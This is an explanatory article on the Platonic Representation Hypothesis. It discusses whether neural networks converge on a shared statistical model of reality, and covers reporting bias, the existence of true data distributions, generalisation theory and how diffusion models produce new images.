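# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: do deep networks learn the true distribution of the world?

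## What is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a conjecture about neural networks, the programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that underlie today's language models and image recognition systems. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, and that they are approaching a statistical model of the world that produced the data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) write that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

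By early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers could see that larger networks trained on more data improved at many tasks at once, but they could not explain why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began meeting with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how a network's internals change as it grows. The hypothesis came out of these discussions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). About a year later, the four decided to write up the scattered evidence that networks were becoming more alike, along with an experiment by Huh on language and vision models. Isola told the magazine that half of the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong".

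### One world, many records

Huh and colleagues begin with a scene, Z, that contains a few coloured shapes. A camera turns Z into an image, X, and a person describes it in a text, Y, so the image and the text are both projections of the same reality. A vision model trains only on images and a language model only on text, but Huh and colleagues conjecture that both arrive at a representation of Z.

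In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners chained all their lives see only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole of reality. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data, the prisoners are the networks, and the world outside the cave is the ordinary world of events that photographs and sentences record.

Huh and colleagues take representing Z to mean representing the joint distribution over events. A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of something along with their probabilities, and a joint distribution does this for combinations of outcomes. Suppose that on a certain street, 25% of hours have both rain and people carrying umbrellas, 5% have rain only, 5% have umbrellas only, and 65% have neither. Those four percentages are the joint distribution. Rain falls in 30% of hours and umbrellas appear in 30%, so if the two were unrelated, they would occur together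 in 9% of hours. They occur together nearly three times as often, which the joint distribution shows and the two separate percentages do not.

Huh and colleagues imagine such a table for everything that happens. They model the world as a sequence of events, z₁ to z_T, drawn from an unknown distribution P(Z), the event distribution. An observation function turns each event into a record, such as a photograph or a caption. For the mathematics, they assume that this function is bijective, meaning that each event corresponds to exactly one record and vice versa. They acknowledge that real records don't always meet this assumption. For example, the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, but a photograph would show its color.

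Networks cannot converge on P(Z) itself. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) object in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that P(Z) is the source of the events and so not a model of anything. A network can at most represent P(Z), which leaves open what form the representation would take. Huh and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among others, a representation built from how much more often than chance two events occur together. Two years later, the introduction to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still reports no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is.

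### Representations and kernels

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. At each layer, the network's representation of the input is a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, often thousands. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe how early layers in a network that classifies photographs tend to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. They also warn that "representation" has a weaker meaning in machine learning than in philosophy. Engineers use the word for any useful internal encoding, while philosophers usually count a state as being about some feature of the world only if it varies with that feature and also plays the right role in the system.

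Each network has its own arbitrary axes, so comparing two networks' vectors directly is uninformative. Researchers instead compare the relations among the vectors within each network. Suppose one network represents an apple as (1, 0), an orange as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (0, −1), while a second represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how similar a network's representations of two inputs are. In both networks, it is 0.8 for the apple and orange, 0 for the apple and truck, and −0.6 for the orange and truck.

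| Pair | Inner product in the first network | Inner product in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| apple, orange | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| apple, truck | 0 | 0 |
| orange, truck | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The two networks give every input a different vector, but the similarities between inputs are the same in both, because the second network's space is the first one's after a quarter turn. A representation's kernel is the table of inner products for every pair of inputs, and Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same when their kernels agree on corresponding inputs. These inputs can be of different kinds. For example, one can give a vision model photographs of an apple and an orange, give a language model the two words, and check whether the pair is equally similar in both models. Real kernels agree only in part, and how much they agree depends on the scoring method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026),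 in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of this year's dispute over the hypothesis to the choice of method.

### Two claims in one

The hypothesis joins two claims, the older of which is that successful networks learn similar internal representations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) described two extremes that training might lead to. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks with different random starting values, designs or tasks end up with incompatible internals even when they perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, much as all happy families are alike in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. The researchers favoured the second scenario. When they joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable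 layer, good networks of the same architecture often worked together with little loss of accuracy, even after quite different training.

That claim is about how networks compare with each other. Huh and colleagues also claim that the representation successful networks share reflects a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They define the Platonic hypothesis as both claims together.

The first claim can be true without the second. Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass. Two strong networks trained on this collection may both place cows close to meadows, and the better they learn, the more alike their representations will be, even though the link between cows and grass is an accident of the collection. Quanta Magazine notes that models trained on the same data may converge because they have all got better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Convergence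 between networks trained on different datasets is better evidence for the second claim, and convergence between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, is better still, because the same quirk would have to appear in both.

It could appear in both, though, because people make the texts and the images. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of dragons. The English word "dragon" gets a vector near those for "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart gets a vector near the Portuguese words for the same things, and pictures of dragons belong near pictures of serpents. The structure is shared even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also distinguish five theses that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that representations share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate about the world, that its accuracy is increasing,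 and that it captures what is fundamental in reality. The first is the weakest, and none of the others follows from it.

The second claim has a modest reading and a stronger one. On the modest reading, which Landau and Keren describe, networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. On the stronger reading, they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite this reading when they compare their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful science gets closer to the truth.

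### How a network learns from records

A network's representations form during training rather than being written by hand, and most large networks now train by prediction. The training procedure hides part of a record, has the network assign probabilities to what the hidden part might be, and then adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability it gives the actual answer. For a language model, the hidden part is the next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. After "she opened her umbrella because of the", a well-trained model gives "rain" a high probability and "truck" a low one. Image networks can train in a similar way by predicting missing patches of a picture.

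Huh and colleagues base their mathematical analysis on a different method, contrastive learning, in which the learner receives pairs of observations. In a positive pair, the two occurred together within a set time window, like two frames from the same few seconds of film. In a negative pair, each was picked independently, from any time. The learner has to tell the two kinds of pair apart using the inner product of the two representations, so training raises the inner product for observations that tend to occur together and lowers it for those that coincide only by chance. On the street described above, rain and umbrellas would be a positive pair far more often than a negative one, so their inner product would end up large.

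So what such a model learns depends on which things occur together in its data. If images and texts record the same events, the same things should occur together in both, and this is the core of the mathematical case for convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of it for a related family of idealised learners, provided that the positive pairs in every modality relate the same states of the world.

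### Measuring how far a prediction is from the truth

To say that a network approaches a distribution, we need a measure of distance, and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 is enough to introduce the standard one. In information theory, an outcome of probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so rarer outcomes have higher surprisal. For someone who knows the coin's probabilities exactly, heads has a surprisal of 0.515 bits and tails 1.737. The average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.881 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy, the uncertainty that remains even when the probabilities are fully known.

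Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6. Its log loss is 0.737 bits for heads and 1.322 bits for tails. The coin's true probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3, so the average loss is 0.912 bits. This average is the cross-entropy of the model on the coin. It exceeds the coin's entropy by 0.031 bits, and this excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. In the formulas below, p is the true distribution, q is the model's, and the sums run over the possible outcomes.

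| Quantity | Formula | Value for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p | 0.881 bits |
| Cross-entropy | H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q | 0.912 bits |
| KL divergence | D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) | 0.031 bits |

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A language model's training score is a cross-entropy of this kind, with the next word in place of the face of the coin. The entropy of the text does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A small excess in bits can still mean a sizable error in the probabilities. This model is off by ten percentage points about the coin, but it needs only about 3.5% more bits than a perfect model.

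There is also the matter of which probabilities p stands for. So far every toss has counted. Suppose instead that a clerk writes the tosses in a ledger and forgets half of the tails. Out of 100 tosses the ledger will hold, on average, 70 heads and 15 tails, so heads make up 82% of the entries. A model that learns the ledger perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero, gives heads a probability of 0.82 and is wrong about the coin. Nor do the entries reveal why the coin favours heads in the first place. A network that learns from records might therefore be learning any of these:

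- the data distribution, the probabilities with which records turn up in the training data (82% heads in the ledger);
- the event distribution, P(Z), the joint probabilities of the events that the records are records of (70% heads on the table);
- the causes behind the events, which determine what would happen if someone stepped in and changed something (the uneven weight inside the coin).

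## Is there a true distribution of world events for a network to learn?

A network could carry the event distribution in its outputs or in its representations. In a language model the outputs are the easier place to look, because next-token probabilities already amount to a joint distribution over whole texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

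P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "black" a probability of 0.002 as the first word of a text, and "sheep" a probability of 0.05 after "black", it gives texts that begin with "black sheep" a probability of 0.0001. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that next-token probabilities and whole-text probabilities are equivalent statistically but not computationally. For example, a person can easily write a large number followed by its prime factors by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number.

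A distribution over texts differs from a distribution over events because many strings can report the same event. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" both do, for example, so the probability of the event would have to be a sum over every string that reports it. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) doubt that anyone can list all such strings in general, and ask where a string like "probably heads" would belong. They also note that training a model to answer questions changes what its probabilities mean. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best answer to "which side will come up?" is always "heads", so a model that gives only the best answer assigns heads a probability of 1. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state the event's probability in its answer instead of reading it off the token probabilities.

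### The colour of sheep

Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and the rest are black. Writers mention the colour of only 1% of the white sheep they write about, but 30% of the black ones. For 10,000 sheep, the numbers are as follows.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 9,500 | 500 |
| Share whose colour writers mention | 1% | 30% |
| Mentions of colour | 95 | 150 |
| Share of all mentions | 39% | 61% |

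When a text gives the colour of a sheep, the colour is black 61% of the time. A text model with zero KL divergence from the data distribution reproduces this frequency, which is twelve times the actual share of sheep that are black.

More text of the same kind would not correct the figure. In a second country, 61% of sheep might be black, and writers might mention the colour of about one sheep in 40, whatever its colour. Its texts would mention black and white sheep as often as the first country's do, so nobody could use those mentions to tell the countries apart. The mentions alone don't show how likely writers are to mention a sheep of each colour. Someone who knew those rates for the first country could divide the 150 mentions of black sheep by 0.30 and the 95 mentions of white sheep by 0.01 to recover the 500 black and 9,500 white sheep.

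Other sentences might show that most sheep are white. A book on farming may say so directly, and a story may imply it by describing a black lamb that stands out from the flock. A network that predicts all of these texts well might represent both the 95% and the habits of writers, and combine them to get 61% where a writer mentions a colour. Another network might store only the 61%. Both would give the same probabilities for colour mentions, so telling them apart would require other prompts or a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's representation. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about representations, so an output of 61% does not refute it.

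The mathematical argument for the hypothesis assumes a one-to-one observation function, so it does not cover these writers' descriptions. They write "a sheep" for both white and black sheep, and they describe the same black sheep differently on different days. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect such biases in the data more accurately, not to lose them. The rate of colour mentions would then settle at 61%.

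### Reporting bias in real data

Researchers call this effect reporting bias, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes as the discrepancy between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. The standard example is that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so writers seldom have a reason to mention it.

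Bananas are a real counterpart to the sheep, since "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of 521 objects and compared the answers with people's judgements. For objects with a single typical colour, the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in the books was right 44% of the time, and small language models did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM were right more than 80% of the time after seeing five examples.

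The large models were therefore doing more than repeating which colour word appears next to which noun. However, the prompt began "It is known that most", and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how people use "most", or picked up typical colours from longer passages. Either way, the information came from other sentences in the data, as with the book on farming. So a text model can recover some facts that writers usually leave out, as long as they state them somewhere.

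Photo captions also usually leave out spatial relations and negations. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe where one object is relative to another. Negations, such as "a room with no windows", were just as rare. They also tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on this collection to match images with captions. Versions with more parameters and more data were no better at telling left from right or before from after, and barely better at negation.

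In a further experiment, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard captioning dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% a relation in time. When people were asked to include both, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Since the photographs were the same, negations and relations in time were rare in the first set because of how people report, rather than what the pictures showed.

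The poor scores are weaker evidence, because they measure skills rather than the probabilities a model assigns to events. Some commercial models also did much better. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered 98% of the spatial questions correctly but only 65% of the negation questions, while people answered all the negation questions correctly. Its training data are secret, so we cannot separate the effect of scale from that of deliberately collected captions.

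Sentence probabilities can depart from event probabilities for other reasons too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models give low scores to impossible events, and attributes this to the near absence of such events from text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that a related word can undo the effect. It compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible, with "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is only odd. On pairs of this kind, all 35 models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Brakes are associated with cars, and learning which words go together helps a model predict text. The models were trained only to predict text, so the finding concerns the probabilities they give to sentences, not how a model might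 answer if asked whether a brake can write a ticket.

### Does the world have a true distribution?

The 95% in the sheep example is a count, whereas Huh and colleagues treat P(Z) as a distribution from which the events of the world are sampled. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) illustrates the difference with a machine that makes bolts. We can find out how many bolts in a box of 100 are defective by counting them, with no notion of probability. But if we ask how many defective bolts the machine makes on average, we are asking about a distribution that all the boxes come from, including those the machine has not yet filled.

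Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that true distributions of this second kind do not exist, and that researchers should stop assuming them when they make predictions about people. In practice, they make an exception for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. A roulette wheel behaves steadily, unlike people's incomes, debts and crimes, and extra information about it helps little, so a fixed distribution is a useful idealisation.

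Höltgen and Williamson argue that if the true distribution means the proportions in a whole population, it depends on which population one picks. They trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, using census data either from 2017 alone or from 2014 to 2017. The choice of years hardly affected overall accuracy on the 2018 data, but for around 10% of people it changed the prediction of a well-tuned model by 10% or more.

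The problem gets worse as descriptions become more detailed. Suppose that among millions of borrowers only three share a very high income and several other attributes, and two of them defaulted. Höltgen and Williamson doubt that anyone would call two-thirds the true probability of default for such people. One more borrower would change the default rate to a half or three-quarters, and a lender would do better to rely on the general tendency of people with high incomes to repay. Coarser descriptions cover more people, but it is unclear which description to use. A person's estimated risk of lung cancer depends on whether they are grouped with people of the same age, with other smokers or with residents of the same country, and a complete description fits only that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

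P(Z) is an extreme case because it is a distribution over entire sequences of events, and the world supplies only one. The mathematics of the hypothesis requires less, because the contrastive learner that Huh and colleagues analyse uses only how often pairs of observations occur close together. One could define these frequencies as counts over the actual history, without assuming that the history was drawn from a distribution.

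Höltgen and Williamson propose a similar move for learning theory as a whole. Their framework starts from a finite set of l + k records, of which l serve for training, and considers every possible way of choosing those l. Let h be the VC dimension of a class of predictors, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If k is at least l, and l is greater than 2/ε, then the share of choices for which some predictor's error rate on the remaining records differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

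9 · (2l)ʰ / h! · e^(−ε²l/4)

With 200,000 training records, a VC dimension of 10 and a tolerance of five percentage points, that is roughly one choice in 7,000. The bound closely resembles the classical bound that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik derived for samples from a true distribution, but it only counts selections. It does not show that the selection someone actually made is typical. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that turning the count into a probability requires assuming that every selection is equally likely. Records from 2017 are not a random selection from the records of 2017 and 2018, so that assumption matters whenever a model has to predict the future. The classical theory has the same weakness, because it assumes that past and future records come from one distribution.

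Data and events are still distinct in this framework. Sheep are one finite population and mentions of their colour are another, with different proportions of black in each. But the framework has no single distribution for the world as a whole, so anyone who claims that networks learn the statistics of reality has to specify which population they mean.

### Probability as belief and as chance

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that probability does not exist. He meant that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, which show in the bets the person would accept, rather than properties of objects such as coins. These beliefs need only be coherent, meaning that they never commit the person to bets that guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.5 should be willing to pay 70p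 for a ticket that returns £1 on heads and 50p for one that returns £1 on tails. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 however the coin landed.

De Finetti also explained why people speak of a coin's unknown true probability. He proved that if someone thinks the order of heads and tails is irrelevant, however long the series of tosses, their beliefs must have the same form as if the coin had a fixed bias whose value they were uncertain about. The "true" bias therefore follows from their judgement that order is irrelevant. Two people who make this judgement, and who rule out no bias in advance, will come to nearly the same forecasts after watching the same long series. Networks trained on the same records could likewise come to agree because they share data and assumptions, so their agreement is not in itself evidence that P(Z) exists.

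On the opposing view, some probabilities are physical chances. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result, regardless of what anyone believes. Radioactive decay is the most persuasive case, because no known measurement of an atom lets us predict its decay better than its half-life does. If all events have such chances, then P(Z) is a fact about the world and a network can be right or wrong about it.

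Höltgen and Williamson doubt that physics can supply the probabilities that machine learning needs. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. Even if the world is not deterministic, tiny differences in conditions might put a coin's quantum chance of landing heads above 50% on one toss and below it on the next. A model trained on a record of tosses learns a single frequency. Chances may still be real, but their existence would not by itself make a frequency in the training data the true probability of any particular event.

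### Events as labels for observations

Huh and colleagues can avoid the dispute because they allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. If photograph 17 and caption 17 belong together, for example, the event is just the number 17, and P(Z) is the joint distribution of such numbers. In a footnote, they suggest that this may be closer to Plato's intention, since some scholars read the allegory of the cave as rejecting any true state of the world. They also suggest that the distribution of indices could itself be the Platonic reality.

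The proof still works on this reading, because the only thing it assumes about events is that they match observations one-to-one. But the claim that networks model reality then means only that they model the pattern common to several sets of records. For a model trained on text alone, the event distribution is just the data distribution, so the 61% figure is no longer a mistake. This reading also doesn't help when two kinds of record disagree. If a photographer takes pictures of sheep without selecting for colour, 5% of the pictures will show black sheep, while 61% of the sheep colours mentioned in the texts are black. The two sets can't be matched one-to-one, because that would require equal proportions.

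### Calibration and indistinguishability

Forecasters have long used calibration, a standard of success that does not depend on knowing true probabilities. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, for example, about 70% of them happen. One can check this from a list of forecasts and outcomes. But calibration is a weak standard. If it rains in 30% of hours, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain for every hour is perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts don't distinguish rainy hours from dry ones. Multi-calibration is stricter because it also requires calibration within each of many subgroups, such as hours with a dark sky or hours in winter.

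Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalise the idea. Take a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years, and a medical board that wants to audit it. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either the real ones or invented ones, which come from tossing, for each patient, a coin weighted by the program's prediction. If the board cannot tell which kind it has received, the program passes. Formally, let i be a patient, o* the real outcome and õ the invented one, and let A be any test from a chosen set that outputs 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, up to a tolerance ε, if for every such test

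| Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε

The more the board may see, the harder the standard is to meet. Dwork and colleagues define four levels:

- the board sees only files and outcomes;
- it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample;
- it may ask for predictions about any other patient, real or made up;
- it may read the program's code.

The second level is roughly equivalent to multi-calibration. At the first two levels, a fairly small predictor can always pass the tests, however complicated the process behind the outcomes. Its size depends only on the size of the tests and the tolerance. Dwork and colleagues prove that at the upper two levels, under plausible assumptions about computation, the predictor may have to be far larger than the tests.

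A program can pass without having found the true probabilities. Suppose every patient's outcome is fixed in advance, so that half have a survival probability of 1 and half a probability of 0, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives everyone a probability of one half then passes, although it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues note that we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether chance is involved at all. Their definition still assumes that patients come from a fixed distribution, and Höltgen and Williamson's objection applies to that assumption as well.

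Cao and Vempala prove a similar result for text, using recurrent neural networks, which process one token at a time and keep a running memory. If training reaches the lowest next-token loss possible for a network of suitable size, then no test of limited size on the next k tokens can reliably distinguish the network's continuations from real ones. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

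The real continuations in this theorem are samples from the training distribution. If the training texts are those about sheep, a network that gives "black" a probability of 61% where a writer mentions a colour will pass. A network that gives it 5% will fail, because a test that just counts the word "black" can detect the mismatch. Comparing the two networks' predictions with the sheep in a field would reverse these results.

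## What does good generalisation show about the distribution a network has learned?

A network trains on a finite set of records, but people use it on others. Its training error is its average loss on the records it trained on, and its population error is the average loss it would have on new records from the same source. Researchers estimate the population error by scoring the network on records they held back from training. A network generalises well if its population error is nearly as low as its training error. A lookup table that stores 10,000 labelled photographs has zero training error but doesn't generalise, because it has no label for any other photograph.

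Learning theory gives guarantees about population error. In a simple case, a learner has a finite set F of classifiers and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n training records. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) show in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the expected population error of this pick exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With a million classifiers and 10,000 records, that is 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any source, as long as the training records and the new ones are independent samples from it.

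Huh and colleagues write the population error as an average over "reality", and argue that networks trained on more data get better at capturing the process that generated the data. The guarantee supports this only if the records are a random sample of reality. A network that expects 61% of the sheep colours in texts to be black generalises perfectly to new texts by the same writers, but the guarantee doesn't cover photographs of the flock.

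### Why every learner needs assumptions

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the previous mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half, including a rule that always predicts the opposite of the day before.

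Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, because it assumes that every history is equally probable. If that were true, past observations would carry no information about future ones, and learning would be impossible. They defend the weaker claim that any rule that uses only data fails in some situation where another rule succeeds. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that doesn't come from the data.

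In the guarantee above, the bias is the choice of F, the set of classifiers to pick from. Given F, picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes is provably better than picking the one with the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as a real justification of the method, but it is relative to F, and whether F suits the problem is a separate question. They add that this question is harder for deep networks, because it is unclear how to separate the learning method from the assumptions.

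Learning is possible under the very weak assumption that a computer program could compute the probabilities behind the data. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff based a predictor on this assumption in the 1960s. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs. A program of k bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so shorter programs count for more, and programs gain weight when they predict well.

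Suppose that the true process has a program of K bits. The average then gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so its total loss exceeds that of the true program by at most K bits. Solomonoff published a proof in 1978 that its errors are limited in this way. Let pₜ be the true distribution of symbol t given the earlier symbols, and let qₜ be the predictor's. Then, summed over an infinite sequence,

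Σₜ E[D(pₜ‖qₜ)] ≤ K bits

The model of the coin gave a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7. If K is 1,000, the predictor can be that wrong on at most about 32,000 symbols on average, however long the sequence is.

The bound does not apply if the process is not computable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if all infinite sequences were equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch setting, a sequence would be non-computable with probability 1. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prediction rule fails on some computable sequence, such as the one in which every symbol is the opposite of the rule's prediction. So no real network can have Solomonoff's guarantee in full. Huh and colleagues cite Solomonoff for the idea that deep networks tend towards simple fits, which they offer as one cause of similar representations,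 but this tendency is not enough to give a network the bound. The bound also covers only the symbols in the record, not the events that produced them.

### How much of the loss is entropy?

As with the coin, a language model's loss on new text is the entropy plus the KL divergence. But nobody knows the entropy of text, so researchers can measure only the sum.

They can estimate the entropy by extrapolation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their losses with the formula

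L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E, the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of the original graphs and got 1.82.

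The difference is large compared with the gap that the formula is meant to estimate. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the first fit gives a remaining gap of about 0.25 nats per token and the second gives 0.16. Changing the fit therefore lowers the estimated distance between the same model and the data distribution by about a third.

E may also be higher than the entropy, because it is the limit for one family of models trained in one way. If that family can't represent some pattern in the text, its loss will level off above the entropy. Huh and colleagues describe the irreducible error as the inherent uncertainty of the world. For text, it also includes uncertainty about what writers will say, since even someone who watched a football match can't predict the exact wording of the report.

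A small KL divergence limits how wrong a model can be. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is D nats, the model's probability for any event is off by at most √(D/2). For the coin, D is 0.0216 nats, so the limit is 0.104, and the actual error is 0.10. But the divergence adds up over a text. At 0.16 nats per token, it reaches 160 nats for an article of 1,000 tokens. The limit is then above 1, so it doesn't constrain the model's probabilities for whole articles.

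Average loss is also insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and a model gives it one in a billion. When the event happens, the model's loss is about 10 bits too high, but this adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss. When the event doesn't happen, the model's loss is slightly lower than the true distribution's, which reduces the average excess to 0.0000085 bits. The excess for the model of the coin, which was off by only ten percentage points, was over 3,600 times as large. A test set with a million opportunities for the rare event has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model could therefore have a loss very close to the entropy and still underestimate the probabilities of many rare events by a factor of a thousand.

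### Why diffusion models produce new images

The relation between training data and the learned distribution is easiest to study in diffusion models. During training, the network learns to estimate an original image from a copy with random noise of varying strength added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The best estimate is the average of all the originals that could have led to the noisy image, weighted by their probabilities. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show how this connects to the KL divergence. Let f be the network's denoising function, f* the best possible one, and MSE the mean squared error at noise level σ. Then the divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p satisfies

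D(p‖q) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ²) − MSE(f*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ

A network that denoises perfectly at every noise level has therefore learned the true distribution of images. Nobody knows f* for photographs, so the right-hand side can't be calculated. The entropy of text presents the same difficulty.

In practice, a network trains on a finite set, and the denoiser with the lowest possible training error can only reproduce that set. Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set has two images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). The model receives a noisy pixel with a value of 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the original is 0.29, roughly a mid-grey. At a standard deviation of 0.5 the best estimate is 0.83, and at 0.2 it is 1.00. As the noise falls, the estimate approaches white and the pixel moves towards it, so the model produces an exact copy of a training image.

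Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality in a diffusion model's output must come from the model's failure to reach this optimum. Real models produce new images that look like plausible faces or rooms, so the failure must follow some pattern.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the particular training images. They split a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no images in common, trained a network on each, and had both networks generate images from the same starting noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes.

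| Images in each set | What the networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training example, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical images from both networks, unlike those in either set |

When trained on 100,000 images, the networks also denoised new photographs and training photographs equally well. That is a small number of images for this task, because without any bias, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that the networks' biases must suit photographs well.

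Kamb and Ganguli traced the bias to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for image models. Each part of the network's output depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that obeys these two constraints. It matches each small patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in the training images, so the result is a new mosaic of training patches.

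This calculation requires only the training images and one setting, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage, so no network has to be trained. Given the same noise as real convolutional networks, it predicted the images they generated with a median r² of about 0.95 on four datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match. For networks that also had attention layers, which link distant parts of an image, the median fell to 0.77. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw people with too many limbs. Near the end of the process each patch depends only on its surroundings, so nothing limits the total number of limbs.

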